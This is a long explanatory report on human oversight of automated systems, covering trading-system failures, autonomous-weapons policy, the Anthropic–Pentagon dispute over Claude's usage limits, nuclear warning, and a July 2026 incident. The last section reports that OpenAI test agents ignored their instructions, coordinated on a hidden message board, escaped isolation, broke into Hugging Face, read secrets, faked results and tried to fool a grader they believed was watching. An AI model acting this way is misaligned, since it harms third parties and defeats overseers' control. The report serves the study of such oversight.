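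A technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. On that server, a signal intended for the new code activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

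Knight's router completed 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 per second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions, or about $10 million for each minute that the router ran.

Deciding was the slow step in the response-time formula. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

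The technicians therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to make the same error.

Knight ended with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Together these positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average. At that pace, an automatic block tied to the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

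### Limits, halts and kill functions

Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC brought under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (SEC 2013). *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (SEC 2010) explains the rule, which applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or appears to be a duplicate. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker cannot simply trust customers to check their own orders.

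The rule also requires an annual review and a certificate from the chief executive. At Knight, the compliance staff had checked whether existing controls worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that he should have certified that the controls did comply.

A broker's limits cannot prevent a crash like the flash crash of 2010, because each broker sees only its own orders. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause across US markets for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In September it extended the pause to more shares and some funds. For whole-market falls, Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes limits on certain index futures at 7%, 13% and 20%,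 with a 5% limit overnight. The E-Mini reached a 5% limit before the stock market opened on 24 August 2015, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

A halt hurts anyone who urgently needs to sell, so the power to impose one could be abused. If everyone knows the thresholds for a halt in advance, the exchange has less room to favour particular traders.

Since January 2018, investment firms that trade by algorithm in the EU have been required to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use (Better Regulation, *Article 12 Kill functionality*). They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. The same law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to combine checks before trading with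 real-time alerts and later controls on the risks they have taken on. A person designated by senior management must authorise a new algorithm before the firm uses it.

Trading venues must also have a kill function. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, in the FCA's handbook, a venue must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member cannot do so itself and asks the venue to, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. This provides a backup when the firm's own systems are at fault.

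A kill function cannot undo a completed trade. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything the router had bought by then.

### What still failed at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the mistake got past a series of checks.

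A data feed was down, so the field that the trader used to check the value showed minus 58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for the sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Blocks that nobody could override removed $248 billion of orders. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

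Later controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, and the trading algorithm was spreading the sale over the day. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket. But a major European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup took longer to notice the problem than to cancel the order. The algorithm began at 08:56:40, the trader saw a strange risk figure at 09:07, and he or she had cancelled the order by 09:10:30, after several attempts. The team that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk that morning because of planned leave. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. It called colleagues and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling, although the cause was visible on its own monitoring system. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of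 the alerts, and this team emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from start to stop | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Slowest step | Deciding to disconnect | Noticing the error |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | About $10 million | About $3.5 million |
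| Missing automatic limit | Firm-wide cap that blocks orders | Cap on the value of a whole basket |

The most useful detail for other fields is that Citigroup blocked any single share order above $2 billion, but in London had no block on a basket of smaller orders, however large their total. Its New York desk had used a block on whole baskets since 2013.

Another control, which suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived, had become too loose. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK regulator that supervises banks' financial soundness, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

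American brokers make similar mistakes. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Market Access* that some firms set unsuitable capital thresholds and some rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work. It also advises firms to make sure temporary changes to limits are reversed.

### Finance as a model for AI agents

An article in the National Law Review proposes supervising AI the way regulators supervise finance. A company that deploys a highly autonomous system would name a senior person who answers for what the system does, has the authority to pause it, and understands it well enough to know when to pause it. Written procedures would specify how the company monitors the system and when a person must review its activity. These duties would grow with the system's autonomy. Regulators would not need to understand every technical detail of a model,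 and the named person would have a clear reason to step in early.

Naming a supervisor with clear criteria for disconnecting the router would have helped with Knight's slowest step. At Citigroup, the trader could already cancel the order but took ten minutes to notice a problem, so a named supervisor would have made little difference without better alerts.

Automatic limits are easier to apply to AI agents. A company can cap the money an agent spends, the files it deletes or the number of further agents it starts, and enforce the cap outside the agent's software. The company also needs a cap on the total across all its agents, as Citigroup's basket shows, because a thousand agents can each stay within their limits and still do great damage together. The EU's rule that a firm must be able to trace every order to an algorithm and a person would be just as useful for agents' actions.

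Market-wide trading halts are harder to copy for AI agents. An exchange sees every order on its market, and no order takes effect unless the exchange executes it, so it can stop all the trading programs at once without knowing how any of them work. AI agents have no comparable single point of control. They act through email, websites and rented computers that belong to many companies, each of which sees only part of what the agents do. A developer can cut off the agents on its own servers, but not a copy of the model on someone else's. Lawmakers who want governments to be able to order a shutdown therefore have to decide who should receive the order.

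There are other arguments against the financial model besides this missing chokepoint. Software can instantly compare an order's price and quantity with a limit, but a harmful email or change to a program may look ordinary. Exchanges were able to cancel the worst trades of 2010, whereas nobody can take back stolen data. Knight's router did not hide its error or get around a control. The National Law Review itself warns, however, that advanced models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, which makes it harder for the named supervisor to know when to intervene.

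Personal responsibility also does not guarantee that anyone knows what is going on. Eight senior employees at Knight had signed statements supporting the chief executive's certificate, and all of them believed the firm complied with the rule. They had strong reasons to get it right, as the firm's $460 million loss showed.

According to the article, this kind of supervision has helped markets absorb new technology for decades. Much of that success came from correcting rules and limits after something had gone wrong. Citigroup, for example, added the missing block on whole baskets 11 days after its error, long after the market had recovered. A developer could also improve its limits after a small accident, but this method offers no protection if the first serious failure is irreversible.

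## Human control over weapons and nuclear launch

No army can undo a strike that hits the wrong people. Most governments accept that people must stay responsible for lethal force, but they disagree about what a person must know and do before a weapon fires, and whether a treaty should set those requirements.

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a remote pilot chooses the target.

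### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*. Diplomats took it up within a year but still have not agreed on a definition. The most influential attempt to define it is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). They draw on a theory that people are morally responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person under a powerful drug does not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person responds to someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the way its users decide, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

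They call one condition tracking, which requires the weapon's behavior to change when the relevant human reasons or facts change. If there are children at the target, the system must register them and act accordingly, and if there are none, it must not report any. The condition also covers situations that have not happened yet, so a good record is not enough to meet it. The paper's example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

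The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The same person must be able to understand all of this. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, then it is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well.

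Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, which puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between two other positions. The philosopher Peter Asaro wants a human decision shortly before every attack, whereas the legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do what Roorda expects. Among other things, a general would have to judge whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Requiring these judgments in an official procedure does not ensure that the general is able to make them.

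The account allows that a commander who knows a weapon cannot spare civilians, and uses it anyway for military advantage, has meaningful human control over it. Control is necessary for a decent use of force but does not guarantee one. Tracing identifies the person to blame but does not provide a court that can try them, so it offers little protection against an unaccountable controller.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the 2023 version is the current edition known to the public. The directive also requires realistic testing, and people who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

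This standard is mainly about design. A weapon can meet it by allowing operators to exercise judgment, even if they exercise none, and no one person has to understand the whole system. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clarify the wording when it revised the directive. In defence of the vague wording, the right amount of judgment differs between an interceptor with seconds to stop a missile and a bomb meant for a house. The United States objects that "meaningful human control" is subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu. Both phrases depend on an adjective that nobody has defined, but campaigners use "meaningful human control" to argue for bans, while a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

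The American wording may not last. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The stated aims include accounting for rapid changes in AI and respecting the chain of command. Two months earlier the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reporters read the unpublished document, and NDTV carried their story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational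 decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could then no longer remove the phrase by reissuing a directive, but would still have wide discretion over what it means. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

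### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The British defence ministry's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the criteria for this class were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's crew chose to fire after having about a minute to decide.

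On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the crews' training had taught them to trust the software. It also noted that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even software that rarely makes errors will mistake some friendly aircraft for missiles, and a crew that trusts the screen will shoot at some of them. The board recommended that operators take a larger part in running the system.

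Patriot failed the tracking condition because its commanders wanted to hit enemy missiles, but its software responded to objects that moved like missiles. In the Tornado case, tracing also failed, as the philosophers describe. Engineers could have known how broad the software's criteria were, but the soldiers responsible for the shot did not have that knowledge available.

The result is less clear under the American standard, which did not exist in 2003. A weapon that works as Patriot did could arguably meet it. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, so the design allowed them to use judgment. It is unclear whether a minute with a misleading label and no outside information counts as an "appropriate level" of judgment. The directive also exempts from its senior-level review supervised systems that defend bases against sudden missile attacks, which probably covers many uses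 of Patriot. The F/A-18 case is harder to defend, because an order to get ready was enough to cause a launch.

The exemption exists because a crew that waits for certainty may let a real missile through, and Patriot also shot down real Iraqi missiles in 2003. Most of what went wrong could be fixed with narrower criteria, working radio links, and training in how the software fails, which would be easier than changing the weapon's speed. Allies would also need to agree on a standard, since the Tornado was British and the battery American. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

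### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that the system rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of the people marked had little or no connection to a militant group.

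The Israeli army denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The officers were anonymous and the army has not opened its records, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

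If the officers are right, one analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. At 15 minutes each, the list would take 9,250 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

On the officers' account, the tracking condition fails, because checking a target's sex cannot distinguish a militant from his brother. But a commander who knew the error rate, accepted it and expected to answer for the deaths would still satisfy the tracing condition. The fault would then lie in the decision to accept so many errors, and calling for more human control would not address that. On the army's account, both conditions could hold, but only if the analysts had enough time to make the required checks.

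Directive 3000.09 would not cover a system like Lavender even if the American military used it, because the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Lavender, as described, produced names, and people dropped the bombs. Yet a list of names can affect who dies as much as a missile's software can. The Straits Times article *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that systems which leave the last decision to people can still vastly increase the number of potential targets, while the time for each decision shrinks from hours to minutes or seconds. Combined with automation bias, which misled even trained doctors, this may make human approval a formality.

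### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The leading proposal is to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would prohibit those that are too unpredictable and those that target people directly. It would restrict all others, for instance by limiting where and how long they may operate and by requiring that people be able to intervene. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.

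The proposal would probably put Patriot in its restricted tier, because the system is built to hit missiles and aircraft. The tier's limits could have covered Patriot's automatic mode. Lavender would probably fall outside both tiers, because a person ordered each strike.

A large majority of states support binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations in 2026, according to an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one (LB.ua, *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН*, 2026). The strongest argument for binding rules is that existing law requires commanders to weigh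 the harm to civilians, and they cannot do this if they cannot foresee where a weapon will strike.

Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines. At the previous review conference in 2021, which also failed to open negotiations, the American delegation argued that a non-binding text would clarify what international law already requires and promote responsible conduct (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as the treaty's supporters agree. Sceptics can also point out that an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software makes it wait for a pilot's approval before attacking.

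In September 2026 government experts reached consensus on a non-binding text, after the United States had sought more flexibility on human judgment (The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours. The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Russia drew out the talks, and because the convention works by consensus, a few objectors could block the majority.

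The conference gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but it did not open treaty negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and reminded states that a month earlier, in a General Assembly committee, 163 of them had backed negotiations.

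The new mandate goes further than anything the talks had produced before, because the experts now have an instrument to write. But the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Willing states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did with anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that build the most advanced weapons, but it could make using those weapons more embarrassing and discourage allies from joining in.

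### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Without a treaty, the limits on military AI come from national policy and contracts. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fought over who should set those limits. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

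Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened privacy. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task mid-operation. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. Anthropic had developed a version for national security work, Claude Gov, but kept its limits on autonomous attacks and large-scale surveillance.

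In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Because the government relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
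| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how the technology works |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question under the law before them was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company openly builds restrictions into Claude,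 so the department could reasonably fear that it would block tasks the department considered necessary. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic refusing the contract terms.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a company that enforces its limits openly and honestly is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to a passage quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling still allows other parts of the government to buy Anthropic's products.

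By then the government had turned its position into general policy. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). It also requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

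The government's best argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse money and courts can strike down orders, but nobody elects a software supplier. If every supplier set its own list of forbidden uses, the rules of war for American soldiers would depend on which model their unit had bought. A company with a monopoly on some capability could even hold a veto over national defence. But this argument relies on checks that work poorly for secret programs, because voters and judges see little of classified surveillance or targeting. "All lawful purposes" is also a loose limit on weapons, because the main rule is a directive that prohibits none of them and that the executive can rewrite.

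A supplier can reply that it knows its product's failures better than the buyer does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports this reply, since it holds that control breaks down when designers know a system's limits and commanders do not. A contract term that rules out an unreliable use passes on this knowledge in a form that commanders cannot overlook. The government can still buy another model or build its own. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where reliability is at issue, but much weaker for the ban on surveillance, because a system that spied on citizens flawlessly would still be objectionable. That is a political judgment, and the public cannot vote out the company that makes it.

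A government's right to refuse a supplier's terms is separate from any right to punish the supplier for offering them. It can refuse the terms by buying elsewhere. Designating the company a risk goes further, since it affects what other contractors may use and may deter future suppliers from reporting weaknesses. The government responds that the failure of a model used across its contractors' systems could harm it as much as a failure in its own. Congress is best placed to decide which uses to forbid, because it is elected and its laws bind both the Pentagon and the companies. But the Senate committee's draft would leave the central disagreement unresolved, since both sides could claim that their terms ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment".

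### Who decides on nuclear launch, and who decides what the leader sees

Despite their countries' rivalry, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House. It was a political statement that did not define its terms or provide for inspections.

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither statement. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a crew in a bunker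 still had to launch the missiles.

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the warnings that lead to it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less. After the warning system detects a launch and officers assess it, a leader may have only minutes left to decide. The leader cannot inspect the raw data in that time and has to rely on an interpretation by someone else or by a machine.

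In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system warned of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the warning. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to judge the warning, and a state could automate that job completely and still keep the promise made in Lima to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

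A short calculation shows how much depends on this job. Let p be the chance that an attack begins on a given day and f the chance that the warning system raises a false alarm that day. If the system never misses a real attack and both numbers are small, then

chance that a warning is real ≈ p ÷ (p + f)

As an invented example, suppose that p is one in a million and f is one in 10,000, or one false alarm every 27 years. Even with so few false alarms, a warning is real only about 1% of the time. If a separate radar with the same error rate confirms the attack, and its errors are independent of the satellite's, f falls to one in 100 million and the chance that the attack is real rises to 99%.

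The second figure holds only if the two sources are independent. If a single AI model interprets both the satellite images and the radar data, the same mistake can appear in both, and the leader would take the agreement as confirmation. In the worst case, the true chance is still 1%. The leader would have full control over the decision but could base it on the model's mistake.

AI could also improve warnings. A good model might have recognised sunlight on clouds, and faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. States therefore have reasons to want AI in their warning systems, which is probably one reason the Lima statement does not cover those systems. Another is secrecy, since no nuclear state wants to explain to a rival how it detects an attack.

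The 2022 wording addresses the problem more directly because it includes actions that inform a decision. But "human control and involvement" could mean an analyst who checks the satellite data without seeing the model's conclusion, or an officer who glances at that conclusion and forwards it to the president. A stricter pledge could require at least one warning channel that doesn't use the AI model interpreting the others, and a person to assess that channel who is as free to disagree as Petrov was. States could adopt such a rule on their own without revealing much about their sensors, although a rival could not easily check whether they kept it.

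## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and locked them out, and OpenAI found out a week later that they were its own agents.

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), both published on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at the AI safety group Redwood Research. All three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and did not see the company's report before it came out.

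### From a test to a real attack

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. Instead, it relied on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

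OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, some of them started leaving messages for others on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

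Early on 11 July an agent got a Hugging Face server to release confidential data. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands there, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to the account in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem related to this kind of test.

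Hugging Face detected the attack largely with its own AI tools and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its internal server. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face, and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted the connection on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

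OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same model family that it had overlooked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

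### Which abilities failed

The ability to set the system's goal was the first of the four abilities that make up control to fail. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Many agents disregarded these instructions once they concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board.

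In training, the model had also learned behavior that conflicted with the instructions. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original and copied it, and the automated grading rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. On the message board, agents then began to take orders from one another. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work that could be traced to it.

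OpenAI could have seen nearly all of this, because it recorded the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. But it had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on internal coding agents and paid less attention to research tests. It says the monitor it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the people who built the monitor already knew what to look for.

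Even with complete records, people could not read them all, because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked results. The fakes they found were small and obvious experiments, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

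Human decision-making failed well before the attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

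Staff had noticed and investigated both of the warnings that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed. They had no agreed rule about which agent behavior is serious enough to stop a test. The leaders in charge of incident response also either did not know about the message board or did not grasp why it mattered. OpenAI is now writing rules on when staff must escalate such behavior and who may halt the work.

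Human intervention came too late on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took control of an underlying machine. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved its assigned task in the intended way.

| Episode | Setting | Time to notice | Time from noticing to stopping |
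| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents get onto the internet without permission, 26 May | Training | Roughly at once | About 40 days, until the server went offline |
| Agents gain administrator rights on the internal server, 26 June | Test | About a day | 8 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July, as handled by Hugging Face | Test, with a real victim | Under 3 days | Under 3 days in total |
| The same break-in, as handled by OpenAI | Test, with a real victim | 8 days, through an alert about something else | 5.5 hours to begin |

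The biggest drop in the attack came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven main coordinators were gone by early that morning. There is no known decision to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which.

Under OpenAI's new, much tighter targets, staff should be notified within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause after an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took most of a day to reach administrator level. But in that hour, agents could still have made about 600 more posts on the message board, any of which could have given hundreds of other agents a working method of attack.

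### Why the agents attacked

Soon after the message board started, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags, and they could have submitted them for full marks without breaking into Hugging Face. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents spent days trying to fool the grader they believed was there, and they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how it worked.

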